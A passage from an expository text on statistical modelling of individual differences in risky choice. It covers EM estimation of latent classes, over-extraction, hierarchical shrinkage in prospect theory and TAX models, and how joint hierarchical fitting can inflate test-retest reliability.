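Here π(c) is the share of class c, f(yᵢ | c) is the probability of person i's answers in that class (or the probability density, if the answers are amounts of money), and the sum runs over all classes k. The maximization step sets each class's new share to the average of τ(i, c) over people. It also chooses the parameters that best fit the answers when each person is weighted in each class by her membership probability. The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

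Suppose four people each make ten choices between a lottery and a safe amount, and pick the lottery 9, 8, 3 and 2 times. We start by guessing that there are two classes of equal size, whose members pick the lottery with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The expectation step gives the four people probabilities of 0.96, 0.92, 0.16 and 0.08 of belonging to the first class. The maximization step sets that class's share to the average of these probabilities, 0.53, and updates the two choice probabilities to 0.78 and 0.28. In the next round, every membership probability is below 0.01 or above 0.99, and the choice probabilities reach 0.85 and 0.25, the average rates at which the first two people and the last two picked the lottery.

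Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can still stop at estimates that don't maximize it. If both classes had started at 0.5, they would have stayed identical. The Zurich 2003 data had this kind of problem, so Bruhin and colleagues had to use a version of EM that sometimes jumps at random to a different region of parameter values. They finished with a faster conventional optimizer, and the whole procedure reliably reached the same estimates from different random starting values.

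EM also works when choices affect later choices, as in inverse reinforcement learning with several groups of demonstrators, but each class then needs its own long-run values. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) presents a faster version for such problems and uses it to fit up to ten types to households' cola purchases. Fitting a ten-type model took about five minutes on average, so computing time is no longer much of an obstacle to adding classes.

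### Choosing the number of classes

Adding a class never worsens the best fit to the data, so researchers usually compare models by BIC or another information criterion. Bruhin and colleagues' supplement allows such a comparison for the same 17,800 valuations by 448 people. With one class per experiment, the log-likelihoods add up to 39,784. With the experiments pooled and three classes each for men and women, the total is 42,327. The second model has only 22 more parameters, so its BIC is about 4,900 lower. Nearly all the parameters in both models are individual noise levels.

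Another approach is to prefer models that assign people clearly. The entropy of an assignment measures its uncertainty:

entropy = −Σ τ(i, c) · ln τ(i, c)

with the sum running over people and classes. With two classes, a person contributes 0 if her class is certain and 0.69 if both are equally likely. The participant with three answers contributes 0.34. Some criteria add a penalty for entropy to the BIC, and others divide the entropy by the improvement in log-likelihood over a single class. Both favour classes that overlap little, which is useful if the aim is to classify people. They can reject a genuine class if its members are hard to distinguish from everyone else.

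The three-class estimates also show how well the original two types hold up. In the table below, the weights come from entering the estimated γ and δ for gains in the formula for w(p):

| Class | Share | Weight on a 5% chance | Weight on a 50% chance | Weight on a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, near-linear | 18.2% | 5% | 48% | 94% |
| Men, first distorting class | 33.3% | 29% | 47% | 66% |
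| Men, second distorting class | 48.5% | 18% | 50% | 81% |
| Women, near-linear | 24.0% | 9% | 48% | 90% |
| Women, first distorting class | 36.9% | 31% | 54% | 75% |
| Women, second distorting class | 39.1% | 23% | 41% | 61% |

The near-linear minority remains about a fifth of the sample, which suggests that it does not depend on allowing exactly two classes. Among men, the majority splits into two classes that differ mainly in how strongly they distort probabilities, while among women the two classes differ mainly in optimism. If the majority consisted of two natural types, we would expect the same split in both sexes. But the estimates are imprecise. The two values of γ for men are 0.26 and 0.51, with standard errors of about 0.11 each, so the difference between the sexes could be due to chance.

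### Several classes from one smooth distribution

*Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) describes a latent-class model as a discrete approximation to a continuous mixture. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) describe a similar interpretation in research on how people develop over time, in which the classes are points along a continuous distribution. They note that researchers often want to treat such classes as literal subpopulations.

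For example, suppose that people's tendency to distort probabilities follows a single bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so there are no types. A researcher fits classes whose members are all identical, and knows that the noise variance of each person's estimate is 1. The best two-class model puts half the people at −0.95 and half at 0.95, and raises the expected log-likelihood by 0.14 per person over a single class. Each additional class adds two parameters, a location and a share, so under BIC it has to raise the log-likelihood by ln(n) for n people. With 100 people, the expected gain is 14 and the required gain is only 4.6, so BIC favors two classes over one.

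A third class would add only about 0.01 points per person, too little to justify it with 100 people. With 2,000 people it would add nearly 20 points, well above the required 7.6. The number of classes therefore rises with sample size even though the population is the same, which statisticians call over-extraction. This happens because more data allow a closer approximation of the curve.

Allowing people to vary within each class solves the problem for this population, because one bell-shaped class would then describe it exactly. But it does not help if the true distribution is skewed. In 2003, the psychologists Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran simulated repeated measurements of a single group with a non-normal distribution, and models with several classes appeared best because the extra classes let the model fit the skew. Researchers can also miss types that do exist. If 80% of people follow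 one bell curve and 20% follow another that is two standard deviations higher, the combined distribution has a single peak and only a slight skew, so a histogram would not reveal the two types.

A skewed distribution might also produce roughly an 80/20 division, with a large class for the bulk of the population and a small one for the tail. The position of the small class is some evidence against this explanation. The average of a tail could lie anywhere, but among men, α and γ for the near-linear class are within about one standard error of 1 for both gains and losses. A distinct type there would make sense, because some participants may simply calculate expected values while others never do. The value of δ fits less well, at 0.91 for gains with a standard error of 0.02. For women, γ is 0.78 for gains, more than two standard errors below 1, so the women in this class also distort probabilities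 somewhat.

### What near-certain assignment implies

Bruhin and colleagues cite the clean assignment of individuals as a reason to take their types seriously. But assignment also becomes clean in the bell-curve population when people answer enough questions. The table compares noise variances of 1 and 0.1. The lower variance would require ten times as many answers from each person. Results are for a two-class model unless noted.

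| | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned with a probability above 95% | 27% | 87% |
| Average squared error of the raw individual estimate | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Average squared error using the likeliest class | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Average squared error using both classes, weighted by membership probability | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Average squared error of the individual posterior mean in a continuous model | 0.50 | 0.09 |

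With the longer records, the model assigns 87% of people with high confidence to types that do not exist, because each membership probability compares only the two classes. Someone whose true value is 0.3 fits neither class well but fits the upper one much better than the lower, and the gap in fit widens with every answer. High-confidence assignment therefore suggests that the differences between people are large compared with the noise, but they could still be differences of degree.

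The table also shows that assigning each person to their most likely class raises the error from 0.55 to 0.83 when records are short, because it discards the uncertainty about membership. It can also distort the class sizes. If each of 100 people has a 70% chance of belonging to the larger class, this method puts all 100 in it, although the expected number is 70.

When records are long, the two-class model's main drawback is that it omits all variation within classes. The continuous model then has an error of 0.09, about a quarter of the two-class model's error even when the two-class model uses membership probabilities. The two-class distribution has a variance of 0.69 instead of 1, so it leaves out nearly a third of the real variance between people and makes the rest look like a split into two groups.

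Classes can be useful even if they do not correspond to real groups. Chen and colleagues found that ignoring differences between households understated the effect of a cola product's own price on purchases by up to 85%. Using several classes may be enough to correct this.

### The same types in other samples

The most important evidence in *Risk and Rationality* is that the same two types appeared in all three experiments, in about the same shares. If the groups had reflected chance features of one sample, they should have changed from Zurich to Beijing, so the differences are very unlikely to be just estimation noise. But a continuous distribution with the same skew in each city would also produce similar classes each time. All the participants were also students.

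Studies of people outside universities give mixed results. Fehr-Duda and Epper (2012), in *Probability and Risk*, describe Andrikogiannopoulou's study of online sports bettors, in which a mixture model classified about 15% to 20% of the bettors as maximizing expected utility, close to the share among students. Fehr-Duda and Epper also fitted a mixture model to a representative sample of 308 adults in German-speaking Switzerland. All the classes in that sample distorted probabilities strongly and differed mainly in optimism. They found no well-defined group of expected-utility maximizers, even when they allowed more than two types. They suggest that people in the general population differ continuously in how much they distort probabilities.

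Shorter records are unlikely to explain this result, because the adults gave about 19 answers each, while the students in the comparison data, which did produce the near-linear group, gave about 18. The adults' answers may have been noisier because they took part online. Another possibility is that calculating expected values is a distinct approach that is common among students and rare in the general population. In that case the types would be real, but the 80/20 split would not apply to people in general.

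Another test is how the classes respond to new circumstances. When Fehr-Duda and colleagues analyzed both low and high stakes in Beijing, 73% of participants belonged to the distorting class. These people became more cautious about gains when the stakes rose, because they gave less weight to the probability of winning. The minority did not change, as one would expect if they calculated expected values. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers estimated the classes from both sets of stakes. Someone who valued only the small lotteries at their expected value would not have fitted the minority's near-linear class well.

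### Predicting choices the model has not seen

*Risk and Rationality* argues for types on the grounds that the same types recur and people can be assigned to them cleanly. Research on how people divide money between themselves and others adds evidence that types help predict choices. Fehr and his co-authors estimated three types, two of them altruistic to different degrees and a third that dislikes having less than others. People stayed in the same type over time, and estimating each person's preferences separately improved predictions of new choices only slightly. *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences* (Fehr, Epper and Senn, 2023) found that three types predicted such choices as well as a model in which everyone's preferences could differ.

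These results are impressive for such simple models, but how strongly they support the existence of types depends on what the types are compared with. In the bell-curve population with short records, using each person's most likely class gives a smaller error than using the raw individual estimates (0.83 against 1.00), even though the population has no types. The classes do better because they reduce noise, much as shrinkage does. A continuous hierarchical model also reduces noise, and its error is only 0.50. To count as evidence for types, a latent-class model should therefore predict at least as well as a continuous hierarchical model fitted to the same choices.

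It should also be compared with models that combine distinct types with continuous differences within each type. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) develops one for decisions under risk, such as buying insurance. Each type follows one theory of choice, such as expected utility, and people within a type differ in how strongly they dislike risk. Keane and Wasi's mixtures of normals also let tastes vary within each type. For the Zurich and Beijing data, such a model could keep a small class of people who calculate expected values and let everyone else vary in both distortion and optimism. If it predicted held-out valuations better than a flexibly shaped continuous model, that would be much stronger evidence for a separate type than the clean assignment of people to types.

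## Lottery choices repeated after a week: when shrinkage hides stable differences

A model that predicts people's choices within one session may have captured only a temporary mood or habit. Testing the same people on another day gives better evidence of lasting differences. In *Cognitive models of risky choice*, Glöckner and Pachur (2012) had 64 people choose between pairs of lotteries in two sessions a week apart. Each session had 138 pairs, 38 of which appeared in both. The payoffs ranged from a loss of €1,000 to a gain of €1,200, and one of each participant's chosen lotteries determined part of their payment.

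Glöckner and Pachur fitted prospect theory to each person's answers separately. All the parameters correlated between sessions, most clearly in a simple version of the theory. Parameters fitted to each individual also predicted choices better than one fixed set used for everyone, so at least some of the differences between people were real.

When Scheibehenne and Pachur reanalyzed the lottery choices, the test-retest correlation of one parameter fell from 0.74 with separate estimates to 0.29 with hierarchical ones, even though a hierarchical model should make stable differences in preferences easier to see by removing noise.

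### The two models

Scheibehenne and Pachur's version of prospect theory has seven parameters per person: outcome sensitivity α (the exponent on payoffs), loss aversion, four parameters for the probability weights, and choice sensitivity s. The parameter s is the person's scale, and it multiplies the difference in value between two lotteries in the logit rule.

The second model, the transfer-of-attention-exchange model (TAX), has only four parameters: an outcome sensitivity α and a choice sensitivity s, as in the first model, plus a sensitivity to probabilities and an attention shift. A lottery's value is a weighted average of its outcomes' values, and a cautious person moves some weight from the better outcome to the worse. At the group's average attention shift of 0.33, a 50/50 lottery over two gains is valued as if the worse one had a probability of about 0.56.

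Both sets of estimates were Bayesian. For the separate estimates, the prior treated every value in a broad range (0 to 5 for choice sensitivity) as equally plausible, and each person's estimate was the average of the values that remained plausible after 138 choices.

### Stability and prediction

For most parameters, the two methods gave similar test-retest correlations, but for choice sensitivity the hierarchical correlation was clearly lower in both models.

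In absolute terms, the hierarchical estimates changed less between sessions. Scheibehenne and Pachur measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of people's changes between sessions divided by the average parameter value. But shrinkage automatically lowers this number. In the sweetness example, where the true weights have a mean of 1 and never change, the standard deviation of changes between sessions would be 1.41 for the raw weights and 0.71 for the posterior means. The test-retest correlation would be 0.5 for both.

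Prediction is a more informative test. Scheibehenne and Pachur used estimates from the first session to predict choices in the second. The average probability that the models gave to the chosen lottery differed by less than half a percentage point between the two methods. Scheibehenne and Pachur also computed the deviance, which is −2 times the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so lower values are better. Random guessing, with a probability of 0.5 for each of the 138 choices, gives a deviance of 191.

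| Prediction of second-session choices | Deviance, separate estimates | Deviance, hierarchical estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, prospect theory | 149 | 141 |
| Same person, TAX | 149 | 146 |
| New person from the group average, TAX | 209 | 151 |

The two measures disagree because the average probability rewards overconfidence. Suppose a person picks the lottery with the higher value 80% of the time. A model that correctly gives that lottery a probability of 0.8 assigns an average of 0.68 to the choices she makes. A model that wrongly gives it 0.95 scores better, with an average of 0.77. Deviance penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so over 138 choices the second model has a worse deviance than the first, 177 compared with 138.

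This also explains the poor result for new people. The separate estimates of choice sensitivity in TAX had a mean of 0.58 but a median of 0.33, because a few people had very high values. The hierarchical group mean was 0.14. Predictions based on the mean of the separate estimates were so overconfident that they had a higher deviance than a coin toss.

### The trade-off between outcome sensitivity and choice sensitivity

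The table shows how often two people with different parameters would choose an 80% chance of €100 over a 90% chance of €50, and how this changes if both prizes are ten times smaller or larger. The calculations leave out probability weights and attention shifts.

| Parameters | €10 or €5 | €100 or €50 | €1,000 or €500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.6, s = 0.14 | 53% | 61% | 86% |
| α = 0.7, s = 0.074 | 52% | 61% | 91% |

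The second person has about half the choice sensitivity of the first, but their higher α makes the differences in value larger, so the two behave almost identically. The gap between 86% and 91% on the high-stakes question would reach two standard errors only after about 180 answers to it, and a whole session had only 138 questions.

Scheibehenne and Pachur found the same trade-off in their estimates of the group averages. Among the plausible combinations of averages, outcome sensitivity and choice sensitivity were correlated at −0.92 in prospect theory and −0.82 in TAX. These correlations describe uncertainty about the averages and do not directly show how the two parameters are related across people.

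A trade-off makes each parameter noisier. If the errors in two estimates have a correlation of r, knowing one error would explain a share r² of the variance of the other. Hence

noise variance with the other parameter unknown = noise variance with it known / (1 − r²)

Having to estimate the other parameter too makes the noise variance 6.5 times as large in prospect theory (r = −0.92) and 3.1 times as large in TAX (r = −0.82), assuming that individual errors trade off as strongly as the group averages do. If the noise variance would be a fifth of the between-person variance with the other parameter known, estimating both lowers the shrinkage multiplier from 0.83 to 0.43 in prospect theory and to 0.62 in TAX.

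Scheibehenne and Pachur checked this explanation by fixing each person's choice sensitivity in TAX at its earlier estimate and refitting the model. Outcome sensitivity then shrank far less. This is good evidence that the trade-off causes the heavy shrinkage, but the recovered differences may not be differences in outcome sensitivity. With choice sensitivity fixed, the model can fit a person's unusual choices only by adjusting its other parameters.

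### From heavy shrinkage to a lower correlation

Shrinking everyone's estimates by the same proportion does not change a test-retest correlation. With two parameters, the correlation can even rise, because the model uses the estimate of one to correct the other. The result differs if the true parameters are also correlated across people but the model treats them as unrelated.

The units of measurement give a reason to expect such a correlation. Balcombe and Fraser point out that if gains and losses have different exponents, the loss-aversion parameter depends on whether payoffs are recorded in pounds or pence. Choice sensitivity, s, also depends on the units, even with a single exponent. Suppose that with payoffs in euros, one person has α = 0.6 and s = 0.14 and another has α = 0.7 and s = 0.10. If the same payoffs are recorded in hundreds of euros, their sensitivities become 2.2 and 2.5,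 so the order reverses although their choices are the same. If people are about equally consistent at typical stakes but differ in α, those with a higher α must have a lower s when payoffs are in euros.

To see what this does to a hierarchical model, suppose that two parameters each have a between-person variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, and that their errors have a correlation of −0.9. The test-retest correlation of the raw estimates is 0.5. In a large sample, the hierarchical results would be:

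| True correlation between the parameters | Population distribution in the model | Estimated between-person variance | Test-retest correlation of posterior means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Parameters unrelated | 1 | 0.75 |
| −0.95 | Parameters unrelated | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| −0.95 | Correlation allowed | 1 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the model misses 94% of the real variance. People differ mainly along the line where the errors are large, and hardly at all in the combination of parameters that their choices determine precisely. A model that treats the parameters as unrelated cannot allow large differences along that line without also predicting large differences in the precisely determined combination, so it attributes most of the spread to noise. Shrinkage then hides stable differences, and both the population variance and the individual estimates are wrong.

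Scheibehenne and Pachur suggest allowing for correlated parameters when the trade-off is unavoidable, and rewriting the models to remove the redundancy. Recording payoffs in hundreds of euros is a simple step in that direction. It changes the choice sensitivities in the lottery example from 0.14 and 0.074 to 2.2 and 1.9, which reflects how similarly the two people choose. Other models probably need the same attention, because simulations by Stewart, cited by Scheibehenne and Pachur, suggest that trade-offs should arise whenever a model combines an adjustable utility function with a probabilistic choice rule. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne, in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, warn that strong correlations between parameters make them hard to estimate and interpret.

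### A few people with extreme estimates

The correlation of 0.74 may exaggerate how stable most people's choice sensitivity was. Scheibehenne and Pachur acknowledge that it is partly due to some individuals with high values in both sessions. The separate estimates ranged up to around 4, while the hierarchical ones lay roughly between 0.1 and 0.3.

Four such people out of 64 could produce both published correlations, even if there were no stable differences among the other 60. Suppose the estimates for those 60 have a standard deviation of 0.3 and are unrelated between sessions, while the four score 2.1 higher than the rest both times. The correlation across all 64 is then 0.74. If shrinkage pulls the four to 0.8 above the rest and leaves the other estimates unchanged, the correlation falls to 0.29.

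Rank correlations are less sensitive to extreme values, and in this example the rank correlation of the separate estimates would be only about 0.18. Scheibehenne and Pachur report that rank correlations showed a similar pattern to the ordinary ones, which is evidence against four people explaining everything. They do not give the values. In their plot of individuals' outcome sensitivity, people at either end of the range in the first session tended to be at the same end in the second.

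Even if a handful of people accounted for the correlation, estimation noise would be a poor explanation for it. If chance alone decided who had the four highest estimates in each session, the same four people would have them in both sessions about once in 635,000 times. Something about these people was stable, but it may not have been their consistency. Someone who chooses mainly by the probabilities and pays little attention to the amounts has an α near zero. All payoffs then have nearly the same value, so it takes a very high s to explain any regularity in her choices. The flat prior also contributes to the high estimates. If her answers are compatible with almost any s up to 5, the average of the plausible values will be high in both sessions because neither session provides much information about s.

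In an earlier analysis of TAX alone, Scheibehenne and Pachur (2013), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling*, called the shrinkage "unwarranted" and suggested that researchers who want to predict individuals may do better with separate estimates. They had ruled out two possible causes. The individual estimates mostly had a single peak, so the group mean did not fall between two clusters, and the priors allowed much larger population variances than the model estimated. In their later paper, they blame the trade-off more and are more favourable to hierarchical estimation.

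In TAX, the test-retest correlation of choice sensitivity (s) fell sharply under hierarchical estimation, but the hierarchical estimates still predicted individuals' choices about as well as the separate ones. Most of what shrinkage removed from s was therefore either unimportant for behaviour or still present in the other parameters. However, a researcher who correlated the hierarchical estimates of s with age or personality would probably miss a stable difference that the separate estimates would have shown.

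Scheibehenne and Pachur also warn that a hierarchical model may shrink systematic deviations along with random errors. Neither choice model fully explains how people choose, so some deviations from its predictions are systematic and will recur a week later, even with better-chosen parameters.

### The opposite finding for prospect theory

Murphy and ten Brincke (2018) were more positive in *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, finding that hierarchical estimation significantly improved the reliability of individual risk parameters compared with other common methods. Their explanation is that several sets of parameters often fit a person's choices almost equally well, and information about the population provides a sensible way to choose among them.

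The two studies describe the same problem, since a near tie between sets of parameters is the same thing as a trade-off. Their results probably differ in part because they compared their hierarchical models with different methods. Maximum likelihood picks the single best-fitting set of parameters, even if many others fit almost as well. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), which applies hierarchical maximum likelihood to 91 lottery choices, notes that without the hierarchical procedure, changing a single answer can sometimes lead to very different individual estimates. In the example above, one answer might move a person from s = 0.14 to s = 0.074. Scheibehenne and Pachur's separate estimates avoid most of this instability because they average over all the plausible sets, which leaves less for a hierarchical model to improve.

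The number of choices also matters. When Scheibehenne and Pachur reduced the first session to 14 choices per person and fitted TAX again, the hierarchical estimates gave the chosen lottery a probability about four percentage points higher than the separate estimates did. The hierarchical estimates had no such advantage with all 138 choices. Records of 91 choices are closer in length to the full session than to the reduced one, so record length alone probably does not explain the disagreement.

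The studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Scheibehenne and Pachur found smaller absolute changes between sessions and a lower deviance with hierarchical estimation, so a researcher who defined reliability by either measure would have reported an improvement. The 91-choice procedure first fits log-normal population distributions to the whole sample and then uses them to estimate individuals, whereas Scheibehenne and Pachur used transformed normal distributions and estimated the population and individual levels together. The loss of variance in the second row of the table above depends on whether the model allows the parameters to be correlated, and log-normal distributions alone do not prevent it.

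### More flexible models and informative priors

Balcombe and Fraser address weak identification through informative priors and their choice of questions. Each of their 143 students made 100 choices between a lottery and a sure amount. Balcombe and Fraser selected the questions so that people with different preferences would be likely to answer differently, and so that no answer would be predictable from another. Their priors favour parameter values in line with earlier research but still allow different estimates if the data support them.

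The trade-off between α and choice sensitivity is still visible in their results. When they made the value function more flexible near zero, the average α for gains fell from 0.835 to 0.722, and the average choice sensitivity for gains rose from 0.656 to 0.934. The two changes nearly cancel out for a typical payoff of £20, even though they look like substantial changes in preferences. The value of that payoff multiplied by choice sensitivity is 8.0 in the first version and 8.1 in the second.

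Balcombe and Fraser also let each person's choice sensitivity differ between gains, losses and lotteries that mix the two. In their most flexible model, average sensitivity is 0.79 for gains, 0.48 for losses and 0.60 for mixed lotteries. Scheibehenne and Pachur's models use one choice sensitivity for all three, so they can fit a person who answers consistently about gains and erratically about losses only if other parameters absorb some of the difference.

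The individual estimates need the same caution as those from the repeated lotteries. Balcombe and Fraser report that all 143 people have an α below 1 for gains, as prospect theory predicts. But these are posterior means, which range from 0.47 to 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.09, and heavy shrinkage could have pulled some people's estimates below 1. Without a repeat session, the better fit of their flexible model does not show how much of the estimated diversity is stable or how much stable diversity the model has removed.

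A repeat session is most useful if the researcher compares the preferences that the parameters imply, because seemingly different sets of parameters can produce very similar preferences. Zeisberger, Vrecko and Langer (2012) make this argument in *Measuring the Time Stability of Prospect Theory Preferences*. They measured the parameters of 86 people twice, a month apart, with a method designed to account for such similarities. The averages were very stable, but a third of the individuals changed significantly. For those people, a low correlation between sessions may partly reflect real changes in preference, which neither shrinkage nor longer questionnaires would remove.

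## Hierarchical estimation and the reported rise in reliability

For the repeated lottery choices, hierarchical estimation lowered the test-retest correlation of choice sensitivity. Several studies of other psychological tasks report an increase, often a large one. The researchers argue that people differ in stable ways that simple scores are too noisy to show.

The argument is a response to a problem that Hedge, Powell and Sumner described in *The reliability paradox* (2018). Some tasks produce the same average effect in almost every experiment but do not rank individuals consistently. In the Stroop task, for instance, people are slower to name the colour of the word "red" when it appears in blue, but the size of a person's slowdown had an ICC of only 0.60 and 0.66 in two samples. Studies need more people when reliability is low. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3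 between two measures, a researcher needs 82 people if both measures are perfectly reliable and 239 if both have a reliability of 0.6.

### Delay discounting and response times

Haines, Kvam and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Using Generative Models to Advance Psychological Science*, reanalysed data from several such tasks. The one closest to the choices discussed so far is delay discounting, in which people choose between a smaller amount of money soon and a larger amount later. The usual hyperbolic model gives a delayed amount the value

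value = amount / (1 + k · delay)

where k is the person's discounting rate. If k is 0.01 per day, $100 in 100 days is worth $50 now. The second parameter is choice sensitivity, the person's scale.

Haines and colleagues first estimated both parameters separately for each person and session by maximum likelihood, and correlated the estimates across the two sessions. They then fitted a hierarchical model to everyone's choices in both sessions at once. This model assumes that a person's two values of a parameter come from a joint normal distribution, and the correlation in that distribution is one of the things it estimates. The table gives the results with 95% intervals, together with three response-time tasks that they treated in the same way:

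| Measure | Separate estimates | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting rate | 0.64 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.84) |
| Choice sensitivity in discounting | 0.54 (0.33 to 0.70) | 0.73 (0.55 to 0.90) |
| Stroop effect, first sample | 0.50 (0.25 to 0.69) | 0.76 (0.46 to 1.00) |
| Flanker effect, second sample | −0.13 (−0.37 to 0.13) | 0.64 (0.35 to 0.89) |
| Implicit association test on race | 0.45 (0.30 to 0.59) | 0.83 (0.73 to 0.93) |

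In the flanker task, people respond to an arrow and try to ignore the arrows around it. The implicit association test infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures. The last three rows come from models in which response times follow a normal distribution.

The increases for discounting are modest, and the intervals overlap. Their width suggests a sample of only about 60 people. The increases for response times are much larger, but they depend on the assumed distribution. For the implicit association test, the hierarchical correlation is 0.83 with a normal distribution and 0.57 with a skewed distribution, which generally fits response times better.

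The two columns also measure different things. The first is the correlation between two sets of noisy estimates, and the second is the group-level correlation between the true parameters. Haines and colleagues make this point when they compare their correlation to a "dis-attenuated" one, meaning one corrected for noise. The second column would therefore be higher than the first even if the hierarchical model did not improve anyone's estimate.

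### Reversal learning

Waltmann, Schlagenhauf and Deserno (2022), in *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, give more of the intermediate steps. Forty healthy adults played a card game twice, a week apart. In each of 160 trials, they chose between two cards. One card had an 80% chance of winning 10 cents, and the other had a 20% chance. The cards swapped probabilities five times without warning. The analysis left out two participants who performed at chance level.

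Waltmann and colleagues computed the ICC of each behavioural measure in four ways. They used simple proportions, estimates from a hierarchical model fitted to each session separately, estimates from a hierarchical model fitted to both sessions jointly, and finally the variances inside the joint model:

| Measure | Simple proportions | Sessions fitted separately | Sessions fitted jointly | Variances in the joint model |
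|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better card | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Sticking with a losing card (perseveration) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Switching after a loss | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Hierarchical estimation hardly improved reliability when each session had its own model, and it lowered it for perseveration. This is expected when everyone makes the same number of choices, because shrinkage is then similar for all. The reported increase came from fitting the two sessions together. The sample is also small, and with 38 people, a reliability estimate of 0.41 is compatible with true values from about 0.1 to 0.65.

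Waltmann and colleagues also fitted reinforcement learning models, which describe how people learn the value of each card from its outcomes. After each choice,

new value = old value + α · (outcome − old value)

where α is the learning rate. To see how the estimation method affects reliability, they simulated 100 data sets from the parameters of their participants and refitted the models. In the best-fitting model, the average ICC of the learning rate was 0.19 with maximum likelihood and 0.71 with a population distribution estimated from the group. But in a more complex model with a separate learning rate for wins, the ICC of that parameter was −0.04 with maximum likelihood and −0.18 with the population distribution. Information about the group did not help with a parameter that the choices barely determine.

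### Three correlations for the same people

An example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose that people's true weights on an attribute have a variance of 1 in each session, and that tastes change a little between the two sessions, so the true weights have a correlation of 0.7. Each session's estimates have a noise variance of 1.

If a researcher fits the sessions separately, the estimates from each session have a variance of 2 and the covariance between sessions is 0.7, so the test-retest correlation is 0.35. Shrinkage does not change this correlation, since λ is one half for everyone. The group-level correlation is 0.7, and a good hierarchical model will recover it from a large enough sample.

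Fitting both sessions jointly gives a third number. The joint model uses the fact that true weights seldom change much, so it treats a large difference between a person's two estimates as mostly noise. To see how strongly, split each person's record into the average of the two sessions and half the difference between them. The true averages have a variance of (1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.85, and the true half-differences have a variance of (1 − 0.7)/2 = 0.15. The noise variance is 0.5 for both. The shrinkage multipliers are therefore

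average: 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.5) = 0.63

half-difference: 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.5) = 0.23

Suppose a person's raw estimates are 3 in the first session and 1 in the second, in a population with a mean of 0. Separate models give posterior means of 1.5 and 0.5. The joint model shrinks the average from 2 to 1.26 and the half-difference from 1 to 0.23, which gives 1.49 and 1.03. The second session's posterior mean about doubles, from 0.5 to 1.03, because the person's estimate was high in the first session. When this happens to everyone, the two sets of posterior means correlate at 0.88 and are more alike than the true weights.

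The effect grows as the data get worse. The second column of results below assumes a quarter as many choices, which makes the noise variance 4:

| | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of separately fitted estimates | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Correlation of jointly fitted posterior means | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Group-level correlation | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Share of true variance captured, separate posterior means | 50% | 20% |
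| Share of true variance captured, joint posterior means | 57% | 26% |

A researcher who reported the correlation of jointly fitted posterior means as a questionnaire's reliability would thus conclude that the shorter questionnaire was better. Simulations with realistic models show the same bias. In *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?*, Katahira, Oba and Toyama (2024) simulated a reversal learning task and found that jointly fitted estimates correlated more strongly between sessions than the true parameters did. Waltmann and colleagues also found a moderate overestimate in 500 simulated data sets of 38 people each.

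Joint fitting is still worthwhile for estimating individuals. The joint posterior means capture more of the true variance (last two rows), because each session adds some information about the other.

The group-level correlation is free of this bias when the model is right, but it doesn't measure how precisely each person's weight is estimated. If the noise variance were 100, the correlation would still be 0.7 and a very large sample would recover it, but a single session would capture about 1% of the true variance between people.

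### When some people's data are more precise

Shrinkage can also raise the correlation when each session has a separate model, provided that some people's data are more precise than others'. Katahira and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated people whose true parameters have a variance of 1 and never change. Half of them have a standard error of 2 and half have a standard error of 0.5. If everyone had a standard error of 2, the reliability would be 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2, and if everyone had a standard error of 0.5, it would be 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. Shrinkage would not change either value.

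In the mixed sample that Katahira and colleagues simulated, the test-retest correlation was 0.413 for the raw estimates and 0.657 for the hierarchical ones. That is one sample, and the expected values are somewhat further apart. The average noise variance is (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125, so the raw estimates should have a correlation of 1/3.125 = 0.32. For the posterior means, the multiplier λ is 0.2 for imprecise people and 0.8 for precise ones. A person's posterior mean has a variance of λ²(1 + N), which here equals λ, and a covariance of λ² between sessions. Averaging over the two halves gives

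correlation = (0.04 + 0.64) / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.68

The data from the imprecise half are no more reliable than before, and the correlation among those people is still 0.2. But shrinkage pulls their estimates so close to the mean that the precise half accounts for 94% of the covariance between sessions.

The next table extends the calculation to other mixtures. Its last column is the squared correlation between the posterior means and the true parameters, which is the share of the true variance that the posterior means capture.

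| Share of precise people | Correlation of raw estimates | Correlation of posterior means | True variance captured by posterior means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.50 | 32% |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.68 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 68% |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80% |

For the raw estimates, the squared correlation with the truth equals the test-retest correlation, which is 0.32 in the even mixture. Shrinkage raises the squared correlation with the truth to 0.50 and the test-retest correlation to 0.68, so half of the increase in the test-retest correlation is a real improvement. The other half arises because people with precise data have posterior means far from the average in both sessions, while people with imprecise data have posterior means close to it in both. This repeated pattern reflects the quality of people's data.

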